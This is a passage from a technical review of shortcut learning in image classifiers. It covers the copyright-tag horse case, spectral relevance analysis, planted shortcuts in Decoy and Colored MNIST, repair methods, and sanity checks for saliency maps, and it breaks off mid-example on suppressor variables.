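On one photograph of a horse, the network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider, while almost all of the Fisher-vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom left corner, where a closer look revealed the copyright tag. The classifier's average map over many horse images also showed high relevance in that corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues then searched the collection and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs, all from the same horse-themed website. The tags were in both the training and the test images, so relying on them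 raised the classifier's test score, and nobody had noticed them in almost a decade.

The map had only suggested that the classifier relied on the tag. To test this, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's score barely changed. This is evidence that the tag mattered, although the editing could in principle have disturbed the classifier in some other way.

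The 2019 paper added the opposite test. Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the horse detector had correctly rejected. With only the tag added, the detector classified the picture as a horse. This test doesn't depend on the map, which matters because *Feature salience* later found that maps highlight watermarks whether or not a network has learned from them.

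These tests used only a few pictures, but a comparison over all the horse images in the test set supports the same conclusion. The Fisher-vector classifier recognized horses considerably more often in photographs with the tag than in those without it, while the network's results hardly differed. This is weaker evidence than the pasted-tag tests, because photographs from one website may resemble each other in other ways.

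Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier didn't recognise horses by the tag alone. Many of the untagged photographs came from riding tournaments, and in those the relevance often lay on the hurdles.

A shortcut present in only some images can be hard to notice from accuracy. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained models to distinguish horses from zebras and varied the share of images with a watermark. When 25 per cent of the images had the watermark, it changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, but its average rank in relevance maps was already about 2.3 among 12 parts of the image. When a model had learned only the watermark, the change in accuracy reached 50 points.

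### Why the network ignored the tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues give two main reasons for the difference. The Fisher-vector classifier has separate numbers for each quarter of the image, so it can easily learn a large weight for a pattern that keeps appearing in the bottom left. It also learned only from the PASCAL images, which were few and varied little. The network had already been trained on many horses in ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and for sorrels, a type of reddish horse. Training on PASCAL only had to adapt it to the new labels.

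The two classifiers differed in their training images as well as their design, so the comparison doesn't show that convolutional networks are safe from such tags. A network trained only on the tagged photographs might well have learned to use the tags.

Boats revealed a similar difference. The Fisher-vector classifier scored 70.88 per cent on them and the network 77.20, but the first relied mostly on the water below the boat and the second on the boat's outline. For a shipwreck on dry land, the network still found evidence of a boat, while the Fisher-vector classifier found strong evidence against one and classified the picture as an aeroplane. To measure this, the researchers used the boxes that PASCAL VOC provides around each object:

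μ = (average relevance of a pixel outside the box) / (average relevance of a pixel inside it)

A high μ means that a classifier relies heavily on the object's surroundings. For the Fisher-vector classifier, μ was especially high for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear with water or sky. Rails are reasonable evidence for a train, so relying on the surroundings isn't always a fault, but it becomes one when the surroundings change.

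Later papers often describe the horse case inaccurately. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists it among the failures of deep learning. This is the most serious error of the three discussed here, because it treats the case as evidence about neural networks, and the horse classifier was not one. *Feature salience* describes the task as telling horses from cars, probably because of the sports car. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* says the tag was on about 20 per cent of the images in the collection, but it was on about 20 per cent of the horse images. Researchers have since deliberately planted similar shortcuts in digit images.

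### Sorting maps into groups

Someone had to look at individual maps to find the tag, which is impractical for thousands of images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the maps into groups so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each.

The program computes a relevance map for every test image of one class. It then shrinks each map to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell, so it can compare photographs of different shapes. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.

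Next, the program links each map to the few maps that are most like it. Let W be a table with a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be a table with each map's number of links on the diagonal. The program computes the eigenvalues of

L = D − W

which are numbers that describe how the links hang together. (The experiments used a rescaled version of L.) The number of eigenvalues that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them.

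Suppose there are four maps, with one link between the first two and one between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. If we add a weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, about 0.1, 2 and about 2.1. The second eigenvalue is no longer zero, but a wide gap still separates it from the third. Groups in real data usually have some links between them, so the program looks for a gap like this to estimate the number of groups. A standard clustering method then assigns each map to a group, and a person inspects the groups.

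For the Fisher-vector classifier's horse maps, the analysis found four groups:

- relevance on a horse and rider
- relevance on a tag in upright photographs
- relevance on hurdles and other riding equipment
- relevance on a tag in wide photographs

The tag probably produced two groups because its position in the shrunken map depends on the shape of the original map. The same analysis of the photographs themselves did not reveal these groups, since the tag covers very few pixels. The network's maps for horses also formed only one main group.

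The analysis did find a shortcut in the network for a different class, aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For a photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds plain blue bands at the top and bottom. In one group of aeroplane maps, the relevance was on these bands. The researchers had missed this when they checked the maps of all 20 classes by hand.

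They again tested the hypothesis by changing the images. They either cropped the photograph to a square or replaced the repeated pixels with mirrored parts of the photograph, a random colour, sky blue or random noise. Each change lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most and sky blue least, as expected if the network had learned to associate plain borders with aeroplanes. In photographs without aeroplanes, plain borders at the top and bottom also raised the aeroplane score more than plain borders at the sides. The borders affected the network's decisions, but it did not mainly depend on them.

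Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied the method to networks that play Atari video games. One network had learned to score at pinball by nudging the table. It never used the flippers, and they had no relevance in its maps. Sorting the maps from about 95 seconds of play separated the stages of this strategy.

A person still has to decide whether a group of maps reveals a fault, because the program treats a group with relevance on horses the same as one with relevance on tags. The method also depends on variety among the photographs, because if every horse photograph had the same tag in the same place, the maps might form a single group that didn't stand out.

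### Clever Hans without labels

Clever Hans was a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but took his answers from the reactions of the people questioning him. Researchers use his name for a model that gets the right answer from a cue unrelated to the task.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for the effect in models that learn from images without class labels. Such a model turns an image into a list of numbers, and others then train small classifiers on those numbers for their own tasks. If the numbers depend on the wrong feature, all of these classifiers can inherit the fault.

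These models have no class score to divide among the pixels, so Kauffmann and colleagues divided the similarity between two images instead. The similarity is

y = Σ_k Φ_k(x) × Φ_k(x′)

where Φ_k(x) is the k-th number for image x. For each k, the method computes a relevance map for both images and multiplies every value in one map by every value in the other. A high total for a pair of places means that together they make the images similar to the model.

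When CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, compared two pictures of garbage trucks, much of the similarity it computed came from a logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn by matching altered copies of the same image, relied on the truck itself. In pictures of people with fish, all three models responded to the people, not the fish.

Kauffmann and colleagues then trained classifiers on the models' numbers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. To test what the maps suggested, they added a logo to every truck image and, in a separate test, kept only the fish images that contained people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

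| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with a logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The added logo plays the same role as the pasted copyright tag, and only CLIP lost much accuracy when it was added. When the researchers removed the most text-responsive feature maps from an early layer of CLIP, its accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0 per cent. The fish results are less clear because the images with people may also be harder to classify. The model trained with labels also lost two points on them.

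Kauffmann and colleagues found another example in a simple program that detects faulty products by comparing photographs of them with photographs of good ones. The program relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail, the program missed 26 per cent of faulty products, up from 4 per cent. They write that they are the first to show the effect in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported it for programs that look for unusual images.

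### Chest X-rays from two collections

In the same paper, Kauffmann and colleagues wanted to imitate the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when there were few X-rays of infected patients. They combined 2,597 older X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a newer public collection on GitHub. Of the GitHub X-rays, 342 showed COVID-19 and 193 did not. Every positive image therefore came from GitHub, so a classifier could use any sign of an image's source as a shortcut.

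They trained a classifier on the numbers from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. Its accuracy was 88.6 per cent, with positive and negative images weighted equally. It classified every NIH image in the test set correctly but only 75.2 per cent of the GitHub images, and it wrongly classified 40 per cent of the GitHub patients without COVID-19 as having it. That last figure is based on only 25 images, about ten of which were false alarms, so the true rate could be quite different.

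Relevance maps showed that PubMedCLIP's similarity scores for pairs of COVID-19 images came largely from lettering on the X-rays. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that this reliance on text made it hard for the classifier to separate infected from healthy patients within the GitHub collection. This is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than for the horses. The gap between the collections shows that the overall accuracy was misleading, but lettering may not explain the gap, because X-rays from different hospitals can differ in other ways. A closer equivalent of the pasted tag would be to add the same lettering to the X-rays of healthy patients and count how many the classifier then labels as COVID-19.

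## What happens when digit images are given a shortcut on purpose?

The copyright tags got into the horse photographs by accident, and researchers had to use the maps to find out what the classifier had learned. With digits, they can plant the shortcut themselves by adding to the training images a feature that gives away the label. They then train a network and test it on images where the feature no longer fits the label. They can tell from the drop in accuracy how much the network relied on the shortcut, without using an attribution map.

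### A grey patch in the corner

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a dataset of this kind called Decoy MNIST. They put a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training images, the patch has a brightness of 255 − 25y, where y is the digit and brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A 0 gets a white patch, a 3 gets a brightness of 180 and a 9 gets 30. In the test images, the brightness is random. MNIST digits fit in a central box of 20 by 20 pixels, so the patch and the digit rarely overlap.

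The network was fully connected, not convolutional, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On ordinary MNIST it classified 98 per cent of the training images and 96 per cent of the test images correctly. On Decoy MNIST its training accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent and its test accuracy fell to 55 per cent. That is still far better than guessing, so the network had also learned something about the digits. Ross and colleagues suggest that it did so partly because the decoy rule isn't simple. The network has to find the patch in one of four corners and tell ten shades apart.

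The researchers then looked at a test image of a 7 that the network had classified as a 3. Both the gradient and LIME showed that the patch was responsible. The gradient map also marked places outside the digit where extra ink would turn it into another digit, while LIME, which hides larger pieces, gave more weight to the body of the digit. LIME took 1.54 seconds per image and the gradient took 0.000045 seconds. The maps exposed the shortcut, but under easy conditions, since the patch lay apart from the digit and the researchers knew where to look.

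### Penalising the gradient

Ross and colleagues also used the gradient to repair the network. They trained it to minimise

Σ_n −log p_n(y_n) + λ₁ × Σ_n Σ_i (A_ni × ∂/∂x_ni Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

The first term is the usual training error, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct digit y_n of each image n. In the second term, A_ni is 1 if someone marked pixel i of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the term penalizes large gradients only at marked pixels. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small.

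The penalty uses the logarithms of the probabilities because the gradient of a probability is close to zero when the network is confident. Suppose there are two classes, and the first class's score rises by 3 relative to the second's for each unit of brightness in a patch pixel. If the first class has probability p, the gradient of that probability is 3p(1 − p), while the gradient of the summed logarithms is 3(1 − 2p). At p = 0.99 these are about 0.03 and −2.94. A penalty on the plain probability would therefore be very small even though the network still depends on the patch.

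One could instead reward large gradients on the digit. Ross and colleagues decided against this because nobody knows how large those gradients should be, and even relevant pixels should have small gradients when the decision is clear.

When the patches were marked in all training images, the network's test accuracy on Decoy MNIST matched its accuracy on ordinary MNIST. Researchers normally choose settings such as the penalty's strength, λ₁, by accuracy on held-out validation images, but if those images contain the same shortcut, this favours networks that use it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the training error and the penalty are about the same size. They found that being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but a much larger value reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

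They also tried a version that needs no marks made in advance. It trains a network, finds the pixels with the largest gradients in each image, trains a new network that must avoid them, and repeats. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to reach normal accuracy, but in later rounds some of the gradients returned to the patches. The procedure produces several networks that rely on different features, and a person who knows the subject still has to choose between them.

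A person also doesn't need to mark every image. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) put a patch in each corner of the digit images, which lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 98.7 to 72.5 per cent. Feedback on 189 training images brought accuracy back to within 1.7 percentage points of the original.

### A clean map and a repaired network

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six repair methods on Decoy MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. Without the patch, the network classified 98.8 per cent of the test digits correctly. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ordinary training on images with the patch and for four repairs. The last three columns show how strongly different maps of the digits marked the patch, where 0 is best.

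| Training | Digits | Clothing | Patch in gradient map | Patch in Grad-CAM | Patch in LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 58.3 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 98.8 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Reward for Grad-CAM on the object | 96.6 | 58.2 | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| Added counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

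Each penalty almost removed the patch from the kind of map it acted on, but not from the others. After the gradient penalty, the gradient map was clean while LIME still marked the patch fairly strongly. A map used in training is therefore a poor check on the result. With the reward for Grad-CAM, accuracy on digits recovered even though Grad-CAM marked the patch more than before. Adding counterexamples, altered training images that weaken the link between the patch and the label, worked about as well as the gradient penalty and doesn't require changing the training formula.

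The gradient penalty has been less successful on harder images. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) placed a simple coloured decoy next to each digit and swapped their positions at random. The penalty reduced the decoy's influence but also the digit's, probably because it made the network's output too smooth. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tried the penalty on photographs of skin lesions. In their collection, colourful patches appeared beside about half of the harmless lesions and none of the cancerous ones.

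They measured how well each network ranked cancerous lesions above harmless ones in test photographs without patches, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary training scored 0.87 and the gradient penalty 0.75. Their own method, which penalises a different measure of importance, scored 0.89. The comparison was not quite even, because the gradient penalty needed so much memory that they had to train with small batches. Leaving the photographs with patches out of training scored 0.88, so most of these repairs gave little benefit here.

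### When the colour gives the answer

In Colored MNIST, the shortcut is the colour of the digit itself. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They grouped the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and gave a random quarter of the images the wrong label. They then coloured every digit red or green. The colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in one half of the training data, 90 per cent in the other half, and only 10 per cent in the test data.

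Shape predicts the label in 75 per cent of the images, and colour predicts it in 85 per cent of the training images. A network that minimises its training error should therefore rely more on colour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists this as a general reason for shortcuts, which models tend to learn when the intended feature is noisier than the unintended one.

The networks were again fully connected. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with two simple rules.

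| Method | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the colour | 85 | 10 |
| Always follow the shape | 75 | 75 |
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

After ordinary training, the network relied mostly on colour. Its training accuracy exceeded 85 per cent, the highest expected from any rule based on colour and shape, so it had probably also memorised some of the wrong labels.

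A map of pixels cannot reveal this shortcut, because colour and shape occupy the same inked pixels. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) represents each image as the shape of the digit multiplied by a colour.

An image of three pixels, each with a red value and a green value, shows the problem. Suppose the first two pixels contain red ink, with a red value of 1 and a green value of 0, and the third is blank, with both values 0. One classifier adds all the red values and subtracts all the green ones, so it responds only to colour. Another adds both values at the first two pixels and subtracts both at the third, so it responds only to shape. Both give a score of 2. If we take the largest absolute derivative at each pixel, as Simonyan and colleagues did, the saliency map is (1, 1, 1) for both classifiers. Gradient times input, added up over the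 two colours, is (1, 1, 0) for both. These maps are correct, but they don't show whether a classifier uses colour or shape. Gradient times input highlights the inked pixels in both cases, so it could falsely reassure someone who hoped the colour classifier was using shape.

Recolouring the digit green reveals the difference, because the colour classifier's score falls to −2 while the shape classifier's stays at 2. A signed gradient computed separately for red and green would also distinguish the two, but only for someone who already thought to look at colour. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) lists colour and changes in size and position among the things that attribution methods can miss.

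For the same reason, the penalty of Ross and colleagues doesn't help here. Marking the coloured pixels as irrelevant would also stop the network from using the shape. In their own coloured version of MNIST, Rieger and colleagues instead penalised any importance that single pixels had on their own, but not the importance of combinations of pixels. Because a network can read colour from one pixel but needs several to recognise a shape, this shifted it towards shape.

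Invariant risk minimisation, which doesn't use maps, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in different parts of the training data. Shape fits the label 75 per cent of the time in both halves, while colour fits it 80 per cent of the time in one and 90 in the other, so the method should discard colour. It came fairly close to the network trained on grey images. But according to *Fishr* (2021), its settings came from a random search over 50 trials, and the result hasn't carried over well. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on a different coloured MNIST, where it did no better than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also found failures when it made colour the reliable feature instead of shape. In both cases where colour was misleading, removing it from the images worked better,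 but this requires knowing that colour is the problem.

### Attributing to strokes in place of pixels

In October 2026, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, tried to separate features that share pixels. Their method first rebuilds the image from a dictionary, a collection of small patterns such as pieces of pen stroke:

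x = Σ_j α_j × d_j + d₀

Here d_j is a pattern, α_j is the amount of it in the image, and d₀ is whatever the patterns fail to capture. The program chooses the amounts that minimise

½ × (squared difference between x and Σ_j α_j × d_j) + λ × Σ_j |α_j|

The second part pushes most of the amounts to zero, so a few patterns describe each image. Because d₀ makes up the difference, the network still receives exactly the original image.

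Relevance propagation then works as usual down to the pixels and takes one more step, from the pixels to the patterns:

R_j = Σ_i (α_j × d_ji / x_i) × R_i

Suppose a pixel has the value 1, of which 0.6 comes from a stroke of the digit and 0.4 from a watermark that crosses it. If the pixel's relevance is 5, the stroke gets 3 and the watermark gets 2, whereas a pixel map would show only the total of 5.

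To test the method, Schnake and colleagues took 5,000 MNIST images and set aside a tenth for testing. They made three versions of the data, each with a different watermark on every training image of a 6: a horizontal stripe in a fixed place, a dotted line in varying places, and a small signature in the bottom right corner. For each version, they trained five copies of a small convolutional network from different random starts. They also learned a dictionary of 400 patterns from the watermarked images.

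Next, they ranked the patterns by how much of their relevance fell on the watermark, removed the highest-ranked ones from the images, and trained again. In the final test, the watermark appeared on a fifth of the images, spread evenly over all ten digits. They repeated this with different numbers of patterns and compared the results with those from removing pixels chosen by relevance propagation. The table shows how much they had to remove to reach the best accuracy, and how far the dictionary method's accuracy then fell below that of a network trained on clean images.

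| Watermark | Patterns removed | Pixels removed | Shortfall of the dictionary method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 2.8% (about 11 of 400) | 7.5% (about 59 of 784) | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% (about 23) | 9.6% (about 75) | 0.0 points |
| Signature | 1.0% (4) | 5.7% (about 45) | 0.2 points |

The percentages are not directly comparable, since one pattern can cover many pixels. The accuracy results are more useful, and the dictionary method had the best accuracy for all three watermarks. Its cleaned images looked much like ordinary digits, with a faint trace of the watermark, whereas replacing pixels left grey areas with sharp edges. Four other methods, including Shapley values for 4-by-4 patches, did no better than the unrepaired network on the stripe and the dotted line.

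However, the experiment tests removal of the shortcut, not its discovery. An oracle mask gave the program the watermark's exact location, which a person would otherwise have to notice. Schnake and colleagues also chose the number of patterns that gave the best test accuracy, which a user without unbiased test images couldn't do.

Their description of the second round of training is inconsistent too. According to the main text, they trained new networks from scratch on the cleaned training images, but according to the supplementary notes, they continued training the old networks on a cleaned test set. These are different tests, because only the old networks had already learned to use the shortcut. If the notes are right, and the extra training used the same digits as the final test, the accuracies may also be too high. This would affect the comparison between methods less, since all of them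 had the same advantage.

### What each repair has to know

Every repair needs some information that the training labels do not contain.

| Repair | What someone must know or provide |
|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Which pixels are irrelevant, in at least some images |
| Penalty on single pixels | That one pixel is enough to read the shortcut |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Parts of the data in which the shortcut is more and less reliable |
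| Removal of dictionary patterns | Which patterns belong to the shortcut |
| Rebalancing groups of images | Which images contain the shortcut |
| Generated counterexamples | Whether an altered image still belongs to its original class |

The last of these requires the least knowledge about the shortcut. Bender and colleagues use a generative model to alter each training image until the classifier changes its prediction. A teacher, who may be a person, then judges whether the object has really changed. For example, a smile classifier may change its prediction because a copyright tag has disappeared, even though the face is still smiling. In such cases, the program adds the altered image to the training data with its original label and retrains the classifier. The teacher needs to recognise a smile but doesn't need to suspect that the tag affects the classifier.

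They tested this on five datasets, none of them MNIST. In one, a set of portraits, a pasted copyright tag was strongly linked to smiling. They measured accuracy separately for smiling and serious faces, with and without the tag, and averaged the four figures. A classifier that followed only the tag would score 50 per cent. The original classifier scored 51.3, the best competing repair raised this to 68.7, and training with generated counterexamples raised it to 79.6. Their method also came first on three of the other datasets. It came second on the fourth, tissue samples from several hospitals, with 78.7 against the best method's 81.3.

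The competing methods had an advantage in one respect, because they had perfect information about which images contained the shortcut. But in most of these experiments the teacher was another network, trained on data without the artificial shortcut, and anyone who had such a network would hardly need the repair. In a smaller test with images of squares, a human teacher also improved the classifier, while a teacher who answered at random reduced its performance to chance. The method also depends heavily on the generator. On a harder version of the squares, the score rose from 51.1 to 94.5 with the chosen generator but stayed at 51.1 with two of the three alternatives.

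*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared five repairs on small datasets in which very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the label. Repairs based on explanations generally did better than the others, and generated counterexamples were the most consistent. Both researchers also co-wrote the 2025 paper on that method, so this isn't independent confirmation.

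Their findings about the other four repairs are probably more useful. All four depend on knowing which images contain the shortcut, so Delzer and Bender ran them once with the true answers and once with answers from spectral relevance analysis, which had sorted the horse maps into groups. The analysis worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare. Rare exceptions also made it hard to choose settings, because a validation set might contain only a handful of images on which repaired and unrepaired networks would give different answers.

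## Does a highlighted area show what the network learned?

Unlike researchers who plant a shortcut, someone who inspects an ordinary classifier usually has no drop in accuracy to go by, and a bright patch on a map may be the only evidence. Concluding that the network learned to use that patch is safe only if the same area would be dark in the map of a network that had learned something else. Researchers check this by computing maps of the same image for networks that have learned different things, or nothing at all.

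### Random weights and random labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of this kind. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and recomputes the map after each layer. If the map hardly changes, it depends little on what the network learned, so it can't help anyone find faults in the network.

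The other test trains a new network on images whose labels have been shuffled, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7. Because the labels no longer depend on the shapes, the network can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained the network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. On new digits it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps for test digits with those of a network trained on the true labels.

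On MNIST, they tested a convolutional network with 99.2 per cent accuracy and a fully connected one with 98.7 per cent. They also ran tests on a set of clothing images, and on photographs using Inception v3. The table summarises what they found.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more broken up |
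| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, digit stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but most of the digit still scores positive |

They report that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass and guided backpropagation fails. For one network, which estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map after they randomised every weight. This fits Nie and colleagues' proof that the method roughly reproduces the input image when the weights are random.

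The result for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depends on how one compares the maps. Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels in each map by score and computed the rank correlation between two maps, which is 1 if the order is the same and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers, but much of the similarity remained when they used absolute values.

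We can see why by multiplying a digit by two unrelated random gradients. Suppose a fifth of the pixels contain ink. Every blank pixel scores 0 in both maps, and after we take absolute values, every inked pixel scores more than 0. The rank correlation between the maps is then about 0.98, but it is about 0 if we keep the signs. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment and also found that the image dominated the product, especially when most of the image is blank. A person who looks only at where the maps are bright also ignores the signs, and can mistake the shape of the digit for agreement between the gradients.

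The architecture can also produce outlines in a map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. In a flat area, the ReLUs around a pixel are all on or all off, so the gradient has the same value throughout. At the edge of a stroke, some are on and some are off, so the value changes. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter is random. Ordinary edge detectors, which use no network, produced pictures strikingly like some of the attribution maps.

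### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that MNIST is a poor choice for the test with random weights because the digit is the only thing in the image. If an untrained network happens to represent the image well, even a perfect method could highlight the digit for both the untrained and the trained network, and the two maps would look alike.

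They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the altered images from the whole ones. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each image, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and neither map looked like a random network's map. They got a similar result with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label.

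So guided backpropagation does respond to training, at least when the relevant object could be in more than one place. But the evidence consists of example maps and concerns whole objects. It doesn't show that the method can find the strokes that separate a 3 from an 8, and in Nie and colleagues' tests its maps barely changed with the class. Yona and Greenfeld argue that the test is too weak to choose between methods, because both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass it once the task is suitable. They don't claim that guided backpropagation is a good method.

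Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how the test measures similarity. Several of them developed relevance propagation, which tends to do badly in the test, so they have a stake in the matter. But their main point is easy to check. For photographs, Adebayo and colleagues also used a measure called structural similarity, which compares two maps patch by patch. One of its factors is

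(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. A covariance of 0.5 gives 0.50, and a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. A method that printed fresh random noise for every network would have a covariance near 0, and would get an almost perfect result while explaining nothing. The plain gradient is noisy, so part of its success may come from the noise.

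Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. Lower-layer units that responded strongly to a hat still do, and strong activations tend to make large contributions whatever the weights above them. Suppose one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and the next unit combines them with random weights. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is only about 3 per cent. In VGG-16, relevance maps highlighted the hat and the outline of a fish, but not the lake or the grass, both before and after the upper layers were randomised.

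Randomising a layer can have even less effect on networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In one such network, ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores after randomising a layer still correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should also stay similar in that case, because the network still behaves similarly.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the network changes. But they would use the test only to check whether the map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass, particularly since guided backpropagation and relevance propagation did better than the gradient in tests that blur the highest-scoring regions. This seems right, but it doesn't resolve every objection to relevance propagation. Strong activations in the lower layers can explain why maps change little when the weights above them are randomized, but not why Sixt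 and colleagues got nearly identical maps for two classes from one trained network.

### The same outputs from a different pixel code

A map can also change when the network's behaviour does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a fully connected network on MNIST with pixels coded from 0 for blank to 1 for ink. They then made a second network for digits coded from −1 for blank to 0 for ink. A unit in the first layer computes w · x + b, so if we add a fixed image m to every input, we can cancel it by changing the unit's constant:

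b′ = b − w · m

Here m is −1 at every pixel. The two networks have the same weights and give identical outputs for every digit. Both are 98.3 per cent accurate.

The four-pixel classifier from earlier has weights (2, −1, 3, 0), and its score for the image (1, 1, 0, 0) is 1. In the new code, the image is (0, 0, −1, −1) and the constant is 4, so the score is still −3 + 4 = 1.

| Pixel | Weight | Value, old code | Gradient times input | Value, new code | Gradient times input |
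|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The gradient is the same in both codes, but gradient times input highlights the ink in one and the blank paper in the other. On MNIST, Kindermans and colleagues likewise found that the plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input and the basic rule of relevance propagation gave different ones. Integrated Gradients changed with a baseline of zeros but not with a black baseline, because black is 0 in one code and −1 in the other. SmoothGrad changed whenever the method it averaged did.

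For one digit, they then calculated a shift m that would turn the gradient times input map into a hand-drawn cat, keeping m within 0.3 of zero at each pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The network's constants cancelled the shift, so its outputs did not change, but the cat appeared in the map. It also appeared in the maps from Integrated Gradients, with either baseline, and from the basic rule of relevance propagation.

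For Integrated Gradients, this is the baseline problem again. In the new code, an image of zeros stands for a different picture. If we add m to the baseline as well, the difference between image and baseline stays the same, and so does the map. In the four-pixel example, the third pixel gets −3 in the new code because zero now means full ink, and −3 is its contribution against an all-ink baseline. We can't correct gradient times input this way without changing its formula, because zero is built into it. Researchers have also altered maps on purpose by making tiny changes to the image.

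### Pixels that help without carrying information

Even a map that correctly shows which pixels influence the score may mislead someone who takes the highlighted pixels for signs of the class. Some of those pixels can be suppressors, which are features that carry no information about the label but help the model remove noise from features that do.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two features:

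x₁ = label + noise

x₂ = noise

We can think of x₁ as a pixel in a stroke and x₂ as a pixel in the empty corner of a page, scanned by a machine that makes some pages lighter and others darker. The label is 1 or −1. If the noise is also 1 or −1, there are four equally likely cases.

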